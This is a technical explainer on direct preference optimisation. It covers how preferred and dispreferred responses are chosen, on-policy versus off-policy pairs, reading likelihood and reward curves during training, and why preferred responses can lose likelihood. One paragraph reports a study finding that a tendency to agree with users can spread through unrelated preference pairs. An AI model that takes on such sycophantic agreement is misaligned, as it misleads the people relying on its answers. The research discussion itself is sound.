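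The formula of Pan and colleagues predicts a gain here. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. Right answers are 0.662/0.392 = 1.69 times as common among the preferred responses as among the dispreferred ones, while wrong answers are only 0.338/0.608 = 0.56 times as common. Even with $\beta$ at 1, this would raise a model's accuracy from 76 per cent to about 91 per cent, well above that of the model that wrote the preferred responses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the predicted accuracy is almost 100 per cent. The real model reached only 79.8 per cent, because it has to learn what makes an answer right and apply that to new problems. The ceiling applies to a special case of the formula, where the model being trained also writes the dispreferred responses and $\beta$ is 1.

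The two studies disagree more about the explanation than about the measurements. Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters up to a point. They trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and the gains grew as the preferred responses improved, but levelled off once the model writing them was about as good as the model in training. The flat GSM8K results of Pan and colleagues are compatible with this. The chat results are harder to reconcile. GPT-4o rated the preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B lower than those in the Tülu 3 data (3.98 against 4.44 out of 5), but the model trained on the Qwen responses scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (36.1 against 32.8). Pan and colleagues chose their best responses with a reward model. Neither study tested this, but the reward model may favour the same features as the AlpacaEval judge, which would exaggerate the effect of quality on this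 benchmark.

### What near-identical and very different pairs teach

When two responses begin with the same words, the model gives those words the same probability in both, so they cancel out of the margin and contribute nothing to the gradient. The Natalia pair contrasts "48 + 24 = 72" with "48 − 24 = 24", so the signal begins at the plus or minus sign.

One way to get such pairs on any subject is to have a stronger model revise an answer by the model in training, changing as little as possible. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) introduced this method, and its pairs were much more alike than those in three comparable datasets. The risk is likelihood displacement, which according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) happens especially when the two responses barely differ. (Filtering by CHES score, a measure of how alike the model represents them,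 addresses the same risk.)

Pairs of very different responses have a larger difference in quality, but the responses also differ in length, layout and tone, and the loss does not distinguish the differences that determined the label from the others. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure that compares the difference in reward between two responses with how much they differ in wording and in the probability that the reference model gives them. A high value means that most of the differences between the responses are worth learning.

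The problem is worst when one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the dispreferred ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well a single feature of style predicts the label in such data:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|p_f(\theta_c) - p_f(\theta_r)\big|$$

The two terms on the right are the rates at which the feature appears in the preferred model's answers and in the dispreferred model's answers. If the larger, preferred model uses headings in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent, a rule based only on headings picks the preferred response 75 per cent of the time. More data from the same two models does not help, because their rates stay the same. With many models and a judge, the answer with headings is preferred in some pairs but not in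 others, so the rule becomes less reliable.

Their experiments were much less favourable to delta learning than those of Geng and colleagues. The original preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge rated responses from many models, improved that model by an average of 4.8 points over four benchmarks, including 6.3 on GSM8K. When they regenerated the responses with single pairs of models, the average change was −0.1 points, and the gain on GSM8K was only 0.5. Six models from other families also did worse with the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B pair than with the original data. Using more generators, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most models. Yet Geng and colleagues had matched the original data's results on OLMo 2 7B, using Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. The smaller student or the different generators could explain the discrepancy, but until the cause is known, relying on a single pair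 of models is risky.

Models can also learn unwanted behaviour from preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user can spread through pairs that have nothing to do with agreement, and its experiments included delta-learning pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. The model's architecture can also matter. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its parts. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), its accuracy fell below that of the SFT model when it was trained on the Olmo 3 Think pairs, but the training worked once the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the parts were switched off. A conventional model had shown no such problem with the same recipe.

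#### How large the gap should be

Across the 21 Qwen pairings, Geng and colleagues found that results improved as the average gap between the two responses' GPT-4o ratings grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs with a Qwen 72B response as the preferred answer and a 32B or 14B response as the rejected one made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse. Both responses in these pairs were far better than anything Tülu-3-8B-SFT could write, and both became less likely during training. The researchers suspect the model was learning to avoid good answers.

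A very large gap between the two answers may also waste data. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that the model soon separates the answers in such pairs by a wide margin, after which the pairs have almost no weight in the gradient. This is true late in training, but every pair has the same weight at the start. The *Olmo 3* developers nevertheless called high contrast critical and changed their GPT-judged pairs to increase it.

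The most direct evidence for mathematics comes from *Decomposing the Delta*, in which Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The dispreferred solutions always came from s1-3B, while the preferred ones came from increasingly strong models. Widening the gap between the models hardly changed the mathematics scores, perhaps because Nemotron-8B was already good at mathematics, but science and coding scores rose steadily. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality, as rated by a judge model, worked about as well as training on all 16,500. The best single criterion for selecting pairs was whether each step followed from the one before.

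Another experiment by Lee and colleagues raises doubts about what the gap contributes. They paired solutions from one model so that the preferred and rejected solutions covered all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The base model scored about 71.1 on mathematics, and the four trained models scored between 71.9 and 73.0. Training a model to prefer right solutions to wrong ones worked best, but even the reverse gave a gain. Lee and colleagues infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But nothing ensured that the preferred wrong solutions were better reasoned, so part of the gain may come from something all four sets share, such as additional training on worked solutions. Geng and colleagues got the opposite result with general prompts. When they reversed their labels, so that Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer a smaller model's answers to its own, its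 average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2.

### When a response gains likelihood

The author of the responses matters because DPO only ever compares a response with the others in the data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this into a theorem about a single training step. It compares two probabilities for each response $y$. The true winning probability is the chance that a judge prefers $y$ to the responses it meets in the data. The implied winning probability is what the current model predicts for the same contests. Against one opponent $y'$ it is

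$$\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_y - \Delta_{y'})\big)$$

where each $\Delta$ is again the change in log-likelihood since training began. If the true probability is higher than the implied one, the step makes $y$ more likely, and if it is lower, the step makes $y$ less likely. The change is larger when the two are further apart and when $y$ appears more often in the data. A response that never appears gets no signal.

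Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 80 per cent of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start both changes are zero, so the implied probability is 50 per cent. This underrates A, so training makes A more likely and B less likely until the implied probability is also 80 per cent, at a margin of 13.9 (1.39 after scaling by $\beta$). If training overshoots to a margin of 20, the implied probability is 88 per cent, and the next step makes A less likely even though judges still prefer it.

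Training can make the same answer more or less likely, depending on which answers it is compared with. Suppose a mediocre answer M is preferred to a poor answer 90 per cent of the time but to A only 20 per cent of the time. If M is compared with each equally often, it is preferred in 55 per cent of comparisons, more than the initial 50, and so becomes more likely. If three quarters of the comparisons are with A, M is preferred in only 37.5 per cent and becomes less likely. This is a reason to renew the data as a model improves, because an answer that was worth encouraging when compared with last month's samples may be worth discouraging when compared with better ones.

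The theorem assumes that training can adjust the likelihood of each response separately. In most datasets a preferred response appears once and wins its only comparison, so its observed winning rate is 100 per cent. The model's implied probability that it wins is always lower than that, so under the theorem its likelihood should always rise. Kim and colleagues saw this happen when they trained on a single pair, but when they took one step on a whole batch, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to interference between the updates for similar responses, which share the model's parameters.

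### On-policy and off-policy pairs

To test whether better samples help in practice, Kim and colleagues first trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. For a second model, they replaced the preferred responses with the starting model's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. They then trained the second model further, using preferred responses sampled from it, to produce a third. The second model beat the first in 52.7 per cent of comparisons, the third beat the second in 52.1 per cent, and the third beat the first in 58.6 per cent. The first two results are close to 50 per cent, and the third model had an extra round of training. Replacing the preferred responses also changed both who wrote them and how good they were, so the experiment is better evidence for repeated sampling and selection than for on-policy data alone.

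On-policy data has a clearer advantage in theory. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), the number of samples DPO needs on a fixed dataset grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. If the model samples new responses each round, the number of rounds grows only with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so the same cut takes a fixed number of extra rounds. But the first round must already contain enough good answers to learn from, and a weak model may not produce them.

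That condition probably explains why experiments with different models disagree. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts, using the same judge for on-policy and off-policy responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.6 to 34.0 with its own responses, but only to 27.7 with off-policy ones. Zephyr, which had been through SFT only, improved from 8.1 to 13.7 with its own responses and to 20.8 with off-policy ones. After that off-policy round, a second round took Zephyr to 33.3 with its own responses and 23.8 with off-policy ones. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got slightly worse when trained on its own responses. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied responses from elsewhere and later benefits more from its own. Similarly, in *InCo-DPO* (2025), responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct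 worked better for an SFT-only Mistral model, while on-policy responses worked better for instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

Whether on-policy pairs work better also depends on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, kept DPO fixed and changed only the source of the responses. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs gave a win rate 5.7 points higher than off-policy pairs on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding prompts, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. The mathematics and coding results are a judge's preferences on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, so they do not show that the model solved more problems. An equal mixture of the two sources did best overall. With Tülu-3-8B-SFT, it scored 20.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 15.2 for on-policy pairs and 14.2 for off-policy pairs, and had the highest average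 on eight other benchmarks.

Even a small share of the model's own responses may be enough to improve results. When Pan and colleagues included them in 10 per cent of their UltraFeedback pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2. A share of 20 per cent was no better. When the preferred responses were of lower quality, the same 10 per cent added only 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.7 on GSM8K.

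### The order of the choices

The quality of the preferred responses matters most, because neither a wide gap between preferred and rejected responses nor on-policy sampling reliably makes up for poor preferred responses. They should be about as good as the starting model's own answers on the same task, which can be checked by scoring both with the same test or judge. The evidence for this threshold is fairly strong, since it comes from a comparison of many generators and agrees with the GSM8K results of a separate study. Paying for much better answers is easier to justify for chat than for mathematics.

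Next, the dispreferred response should be clearly worse than the preferred one, but it need not be terrible. Model size is a usable label when there is no budget for a judge, since size-based labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5 per cent of the pairs that Geng and colleagues checked. Given the failures with single pairs of models, it is safer to use several generators and to test whether length and formatting alone can predict the label. Adding judged pairs is another option, as the Olmo 3 developers found that judged and size-labelled pairs improved different tasks. Because the evidence on the quality gap is mixed, a small trial is worth running before generating the full dataset.

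The choice of who writes the answers can wait until then, because it depends on how good the starting model is. If the model often solves the training problems, it can write both solutions in each pair, and an answer key can identify the correct one. If it almost never solves them, the preferred solutions have to come from another source for at least the first round. The evidence for using outside solutions first and the model's own later comes mostly from chat win rates, and the measured benefit of on-policy pairs on GSM8K is only about one point.

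## Recording likelihoods during training and reading the curves

The DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely, so a developer has to record their log-likelihoods separately to see how each one changed. This adds little work, because the training program already computes both.

### Scoring fixed responses

The usual technique is teacher forcing, in which the program feeds the model a given text and reads off the probability of every token in a single pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code that masks the prompt so that only the response counts, and shifts the tokens by one place because the model's output at each position predicts the next token. The code then adds up the log-probabilities.

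A workable procedure is:

1. Before training, choose a few hundred training pairs and a similar number of held-out pairs, and keep both sets fixed.
2. Score every response with the reference model and store the results.
3. At regular intervals, score the same responses with the current model, using the same prompt format and cut-off length.
4. Record preferred and dispreferred responses separately, each as a sum over tokens and as a mean per token.
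5. At the same checkpoints, have the model answer a fixed set of prompts, and check its answers.

Before the first update, every change should be zero and the loss should be 0.693. A clearly different value suggests a bug, such as formatting the prompt differently for the two models.

The held-out pairs are there to detect memorisation, which can look like success on curves from the training pairs alone. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for two passes over pairs of solutions to MATH problems. In the second pass, it ranked 100 per cent of the training pairs correctly and the loss was close to zero, which they took as a sign of overfitting.

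Even held-out pairs cover a tiny part of what a model could write, so it helps to score related texts too. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) did this in *Gradient-Gated DPO* with texts they never trained on. For a prompt about how to play horseshoes, the preferred answer begins "A horseshoe is usually made out of metal". They also scored a paraphrase ("A typical horseshoe is crafted from metal"), a reformatted version, variants of the dispreferred answer, an unrelated remark about chicken stock, and words in random order. If the likelihood of the original falls and that of the paraphrase rises, the model has probably just changed its wording. If both fall, the probability has moved to other texts. For mathematics, a different correct solution to the same problem can serve as the paraphrase.

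Only fresh samples show where the probability went. They also give an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) \big]$$

The $y_i$ must be samples from the current model. The same average over the fixed responses in the dataset instead measures how the likelihood the model assigns to those responses has changed.

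### What the standard metrics show

Most people will see these quantities in the logs of a training library. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the TRL library, defines six that are relevant here. The last column gives their values for the earlier worked example, in which the likelihoods of both responses fall.

| Metric | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| logps/chosen | Log-probability of the preferred response | −55 |
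| logps/rejected | Log-probability of the dispreferred response | −95 |
| rewards/chosen | $\beta \Delta_w$ | −1.5 |
| rewards/rejected | $\beta \Delta_l$ | −5.3 |
| rewards/margins | Difference between the two rewards | 3.8 |
| rewards/accuracies | Share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward | 1 |

The "reward" is an implicit reward, computed from the model's own likelihoods without a judge. A negative reward for the preferred response means that the response is less likely than it was before training. In this example, the margin and the accuracy look healthy even though the preferred response has lost 15 units of log-likelihood.

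Reward accuracy compares changes in likelihood, so it can be high even when the dispreferred responses are still more likely under the model. In one run by Yan and colleagues, the average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.68 to −1.63 for the preferred responses and fell from −0.92 to −1.23 for the dispreferred ones. Both changes were in the intended direction, but the dispreferred responses were still more likely per token, on average, at the end of the run.

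Units differ between libraries and sometimes within one log. In a sample log from Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, the preferred reward is 0.0536 and the dispreferred reward is 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021. An average scaled margin of 0.0021 cannot give an average loss below 0.692, and the logged loss is 0.684, so the difference between the two rewards must be the scaled margin. TRL's log-probabilities need a similar check, because the documentation could be describing either a sum or a mean per token. Values near −1 are probably means, and values in the hundreds are sums.

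### Why length distorts the curves

If the log-probability of every token falls by 0.05, the sum falls by 1 for a 20-token answer and by 15 for a 300-token solution. Sums from a dataset of short chat replies therefore can't be compared with sums from a dataset of long mathematical solutions.

A difference in length alone can also create a margin. Suppose the preferred response has 400 tokens, the dispreferred one has 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05. The preferred response gains 20 and the other gains 10, which creates a margin of 10 even though the model has not learned anything about which answer is better. Preferred responses tend to be longer in public datasets, so this is worth checking. The mean log-probability per token would show the problem, because it would rise by 0.05 for both responses.

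Means have the opposite weakness, since a large drop in the probability of a few tokens barely changes them. If one token in a 200-token solution drops from a probability of 0.5 to 0.0001, the mean log-probability falls by only 0.04, but the model will almost never write that solution again. For this reason, one version of Mouiche and Bahi's method tracks the tenth percentile of the token probabilities in each dispreferred response. The same statistic is worth logging for preferred responses.

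### Four common patterns

The likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses often both rise early in training, because the two responses usually share a topic and a format, and making one more likely raises the likelihood of the other. In the Thinking Machines log, for example, both rewards are slightly positive about 8 per cent of the way through the run. This is harmless while the gap between the two keeps growing. If the gap stays flat, the model is learning what the responses have in common, as it would in SFT.

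**The two likelihoods move apart.** The likelihood of the preferred response rises and that of the dispreferred response falls, which is what most people expect DPO to do. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the margin usually comes from suppressing dispreferred responses, so the fall can be much larger than the rise. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, recorded an extreme case when they trained InternVL3-14B, a model that takes images as well as text, on about 320,000 pairs. Under standard DPO, the preferred reward rose at first, declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the dispreferred reward ended near −25.

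Huang and colleagues describe this as likelihood displacement, but that label could mislead because the preferred response was still far more likely than under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward of +2 means that its log-likelihood had risen by about 20 units since the start of training, even after falling from its peak. The log-likelihood of the dispreferred response had fallen by about 250 units.

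Their own method, ACPO, multiplies the dispreferred reward in the loss by a coefficient that shrinks once the pair is far enough apart:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{r_w - 0.1\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{r_l}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. For two responses of 100 tokens, the target margin is 20. At rewards of +10 and −20 the coefficient is 0.5, so the push against the dispreferred response is half as strong as usual relative to the push for the preferred one. The experiments kept the coefficient between 0.3 and 0.95. The ACPO run ended with rewards near +10 and −20, a slightly larger margin than DPO reached. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image, DPO lowered the score from 88.5 to 86.9 and ACPO raised it to 89.2. But DPO improved instruction following from 0.48 to 0.50, so the late decline in the preferred reward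 did not come with a general loss of ability.

When Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small model, on HH-RLHF, the log-likelihoods of both responses fell. The preferred response fell by 11.90 and the dispreferred one by 26.35, which gives a margin of 14.45. The model's likeliest output rose by 5.85. This is the squeezing effect, in which pushing down unlikely text moves probability towards outputs that were already likely. Texts that were already improbable fell the most, and unrelated responses fell by 27.55.

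A comparison of three losses on the same data shows that this could not have been seen from the margin. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. Gate-DPO is Mouiche and Bahi's own method.

| Loss | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and Gate-DPO have the same margin but did very different things to the rest of the distribution. Gate-DPO multiplies the dispreferred term by a gate:

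$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

The quantity $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the dispreferred response. At $s = 0.2$, the gate is 0.99 and training is almost ordinary DPO. At $s = 0.02$, the gate is 0.02, so training barely lowers the probability of a response that the model would hardly ever generate.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. In another part of the study, plain DPO with the same model, data and training budget lowered the preferred response by only 4.84. There is also little evidence that models with healthier curves gave better answers. Judge models preferred the gated versions 52 to 69 per cent of the time, but each comparison used only 30 prompts, and both kinds of model often got stuck repeating themselves.

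**The dispreferred response collapses.** Its likelihood curve drops steeply while the preferred response's curve hardly moves or drifts down. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces part of this to the logarithm, which magnifies changes in small probabilities. Cutting the dispreferred response's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds as much to the margin as raising the preferred response's from 0.1 to 1. Once a pair has a scaled margin of 27, the average in the InternVL3 run, its weight in the gradient is practically zero, so further updates come from other pairs. The number of pairs that still have a small or negative margin is therefore worth recording.

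Flat curves are also ambiguous, because the model may be stable or may have barely begun to separate the pairs. The second was true of LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, where its preferred response fell by only 0.06 and its dispreferred response by 0.88, a scaled margin of about 0.08. The average weight of the pairs had dropped by only 3.7 per cent, compared with 43.5 per cent for the smaller Pythia-410M. Qwen1.5-7B, a model of the same size as LLaMA-7B that did separate the pairs, lost 6.24 on the preferred response.

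### The 3D-Properties experiments

Yan and colleagues named their paper after three effects that they expect from DPO: a drastic drop in the likelihood of dispreferred responses, a degradation of training into mere suppression, and a dispersion of probability onto responses that appear in no pair. Their argument starts from how sensitive the loss is to each probability. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, then

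$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} / \partial p_l}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} / \partial p_w} = -\frac{p_w}{p_l}$$

When the likelihood of the preferred response, $p_w$, is 100 times that of the other response, $p_l$, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in $p_l$ as to an equal change in $p_w$. As $p_l$ approaches zero, the sensitivity to $p_l$ grows without limit and the sensitivity to $p_w$ vanishes.

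The derivation explains why the loss rewards pushing an unlikely response even lower, but because it concerns raw probabilities, it does not prove that a real model must lower that response faster than it raises the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the gradient with respect to log-likelihoods gives both responses the same weight. Yan and colleagues themselves note in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size for both responses.

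They demonstrated all three effects in a toy model, a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. Four responses were preferred, four were dispreferred, and two never appeared in the pairs. The first eight began with a probability of 0.12 each, which left 0.02 for each unseen response. At first the preferred responses gained probability and the dispreferred ones lost it, as intended. Later both lost probability to the unseen responses. The effects were mildest when preferred and dispreferred responses both started at 0.12, to simulate on-policy data, and the best response then peaked at a probability of about 0.6. The effects were stronger when either group started at 0.02, to simulate off-policy data. However, the toy model trained on the same few examples for up to 2,000 passes, whereas DPO on a real model often uses each pair once.

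The mathematics experiments used 5,826 pairs built from MATH problems. For the on-policy data, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 chose the best and the worst with access to the official solution. The off-policy data used the official solutions as preferred responses and solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as dispreferred ones. The table shows the results for Baichuan2-13B, with likelihood changes per token. An answer counts as correct if GPT-4 gave it at least 4 points out of 5.

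| Preferred / dispreferred | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Correct on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 12.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B / Baichuan2-33B | −0.05 | −0.06 | 14.4% |
| Official solutions / Baichuan2-33B | +0.05 | −0.31 | 9.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B / Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 12.8% |
| Official solutions / Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 9.3% |

The only run in which the preferred response became less likely had the best score. Two runs in which it became more likely left the model worse at mathematics than before. The likelihood curve for the preferred response would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between these runs.

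Yan and colleagues explain the ranking by how quickly the likelihood of the dispreferred response fell, which was slowest in the best run. This fits only partly, since the likelihood fell faster in the run that scored 12.8 per cent than in the one that scored 9.3. The source of the preferred solutions fits the ranking better, since both runs that used official solutions did badly and both that used Baichuan solutions improved. The Baichuan solutions were not really on-policy for the 13B model, because the larger 33B model had written them. The 13B model gave them a log-likelihood of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 from the 33B model, though it gave the official solutions an even lower likelihood.

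The results for the larger model, Baichuan2-33B, do little to settle the question. It scored 36.5 per cent before training and between 36.6 and 38.1 per cent after it, and with 2,000 test questions, differences this small could be due to chance. The difference between DPO, which scored 37.5 per cent, and Flex-DPO, a version with a smaller $\beta$ for the dispreferred response, which scored 38.0 per cent, could also be due to chance.

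### Reward accuracy and answer quality

Reward accuracy measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), Ministral-8B's reward accuracy on legal answers was 56.4 per cent before training, 58.3 after SFT and 91.7 after DPO on the same data. The paper attributes the difference to DPO directly optimising the quantity that the test measures. High reward accuracy is useful in a model that ranks answers, but it is not evidence that the model writes better legal answers.

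Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, compared the training metrics with performance on real tasks. He built 161 pairs from the successes and failures of Qwen3.5-9B as a customer-service agent, trained 16 versions with different settings, and tested each on 375 tasks. He gives the metrics for three of them:

| Version | Preferred reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
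|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Better overall |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, faster learning | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Failed in airline and retail tasks |

The version with the highest accuracy and the largest margin was one of the failures. Tang found the sign of the preferred reward most useful for choosing a checkpoint, but this is only a rule of thumb, because it comes from one model with no repeated runs. It also seems to contradict the Baichuan result, where the likelihood of the preferred response fell in the best run. The kind of response may explain the difference. Tang's preferred responses are single actions that had led the agent to success, so making them less likely directly damages what the agent could already do. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, so a model can become less likely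 to write one of them and still solve the problem.

A higher likelihood for preferred responses does not always lead to better answers. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tracked two Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, during training with DPO and two related losses, including IPO. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Neither a higher likelihood for preferred responses nor a larger gap between preferred and rejected responses reliably improved the win probability. In some DPO and IPO runs, very large gaps coincided with worse answers after about 1,000 steps.

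They propose two further curves as warning signs, both based on the model's ten likeliest next tokens. The first is the entropy of those ten, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. If entropy rises while the likelihood of the preferred response falls, the preferred tokens probably still lead, but by less. If entropy then falls, other tokens have become likelier than the preferred ones. The second curve is the total probability of the ten. When it falls, the model picks unlikely tokens more often, and its answers can become erratic, such as switching language partway through.

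## Why the preferred response can become less likely

DPO includes one term that raises the log-likelihood of the preferred response and another that lowers that of the dispreferred response. Both log-likelihoods depend on the same parameters, so the second term can also lower the preferred response's log-likelihood, sometimes by more than the first term raises it.

### The first-order condition

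Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, that is, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each of them fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters by $c\,(g_w - g_l)$, where $c$ is a positive number that combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and the pair's weight. If the step is small, the log-likelihoods change by approximately

$$\delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big)$$

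$$\delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx c\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. The preferred response becomes less likely when

$$\langle g_w, g_l \rangle > \|g_w\|^2$$

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, built their analysis of likelihood displacement on this expression.

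Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$. The inner product is 2 and the squared length of $g_w$ is 1, so the preferred response's log-likelihood changes by $c - 2c = -c$. The dispreferred response's log-likelihood changes by $2c - 5c = -3c$. The margin grows by $2c$, so the loss falls even though both responses become less likely.

The learning rate, $\beta$ and the reference model enter only through $c$. For a single pair at a given moment, they affect how far the preferred response moves but not whether it rises or falls. (Most training programs use an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, so the condition is only approximate in practice.)

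An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the preferred response can become less likely only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. Gradients tend to be longer for unlikely responses, because a token's gradient grows as its probability falls. The two gradients point in similar directions when the model represents the two responses in similar ways. The preferred response is therefore most at risk of becoming less likely when the dispreferred response is unlikely, closely resembles the preferred one, or both.

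### The squeezing effect

Pushing down unlikely responses is dangerous because of how a model computes probabilities. It gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum so that the probabilities add up to one. A unit step against an output with probability $p$ lowers its logit by $1 - p$ and raises every other output's logit by that other output's own probability. Outputs that were already likely therefore gain the most. Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

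Suppose a model has only three possible outputs. The most likely one has a probability of 0.90, the preferred one 0.08 and the dispreferred one 0.02. The table shows the probabilities after one unit step of each of three kinds.

| Output | Before | Against the dispreferred output only | Against the likeliest output only | Full DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.90 | 0.959 | 0.884 | 0.800 |
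| Preferred | 0.08 | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.193 |
| Dispreferred | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.007 |

A step against the dispreferred output alone reduces the preferred output's probability by more than half, and the most likely output gains that probability. A step against the most likely output has a much smaller effect, because it lowers that output's logit by only 0.10, compared with 0.98 for the dispreferred output. The preferred output then becomes slightly more likely.

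Ren and Sutherland proved part of this pattern for a simple classifier. The output that training pushes down always loses probability, and the most likely of the others always gains. They also simulated a classifier with 50 outputs. When they pushed down an output with a probability of roughly 0.00001, the most likely output gained probability and all the others lost it, including three that had been fairly likely. When they pushed down the most likely output instead, those three gained and the rest hardly changed. This is one reason on-policy data might work better, since a response the model has just sampled is less likely to be in a region of very low probability.

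The last column of the table adds the other half of the DPO loss, the upward push on the preferred output, which cancels the squeezing. The combined step raises the preferred output's logit by 1, lowers the dispreferred output's logit by 1 and leaves the most likely output's logit unchanged, so the preferred output's probability rises to 0.19. The first-order condition also implies an increase, because the inner product of the two gradients (0.72) is smaller than the squared length of the preferred gradient (1.66).

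Razin and colleagues proved more generally that if both responses are single tokens that follow the same prompt, and training changes only the output layer, the preferred response can never become less likely. Ren and Sutherland accept in an appendix that the two pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, but they argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ. The squeezing effect alone therefore cannot explain displacement, which also requires that training change the hidden representations or that the two responses continue from different contexts.

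Contexts differ in nearly every real pair, because each token depends on the ones before it. In the Natalia pair, the words "clips in total" follow "48 + 24 = 72" in one response and "48 − 24 = 24" in the other, so the upward and downward pushes on them do not cancel out. Suppose the model gives "clips" a probability of 0.95 after the correct sum and 0.6 after the wrong one. The upward push on "clips" is then proportional to 0.05 and the downward push to 0.4, eight times as strong. If the model represents the two contexts in almost the same way, "clips" becomes less likely in both. The preferred response can thus lose likelihood on words unrelated to the error, even while the plus sign becomes more likely.

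### Tracking where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and, separately, on 5,000 from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-likelihood of 14 kinds of text, including paraphrases of both responses, answers to other questions, unrelated sentences and shuffled words.

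During SFT on the preferred responses, those responses became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of them tended to become more likely at first and then less likely, while versions with the words shuffled became less likely throughout. Preferred answers to other training questions also kept becoming more likely, even when they followed a prompt they did not answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause some hallucinations, because the model may answer one question with material it learned for another.

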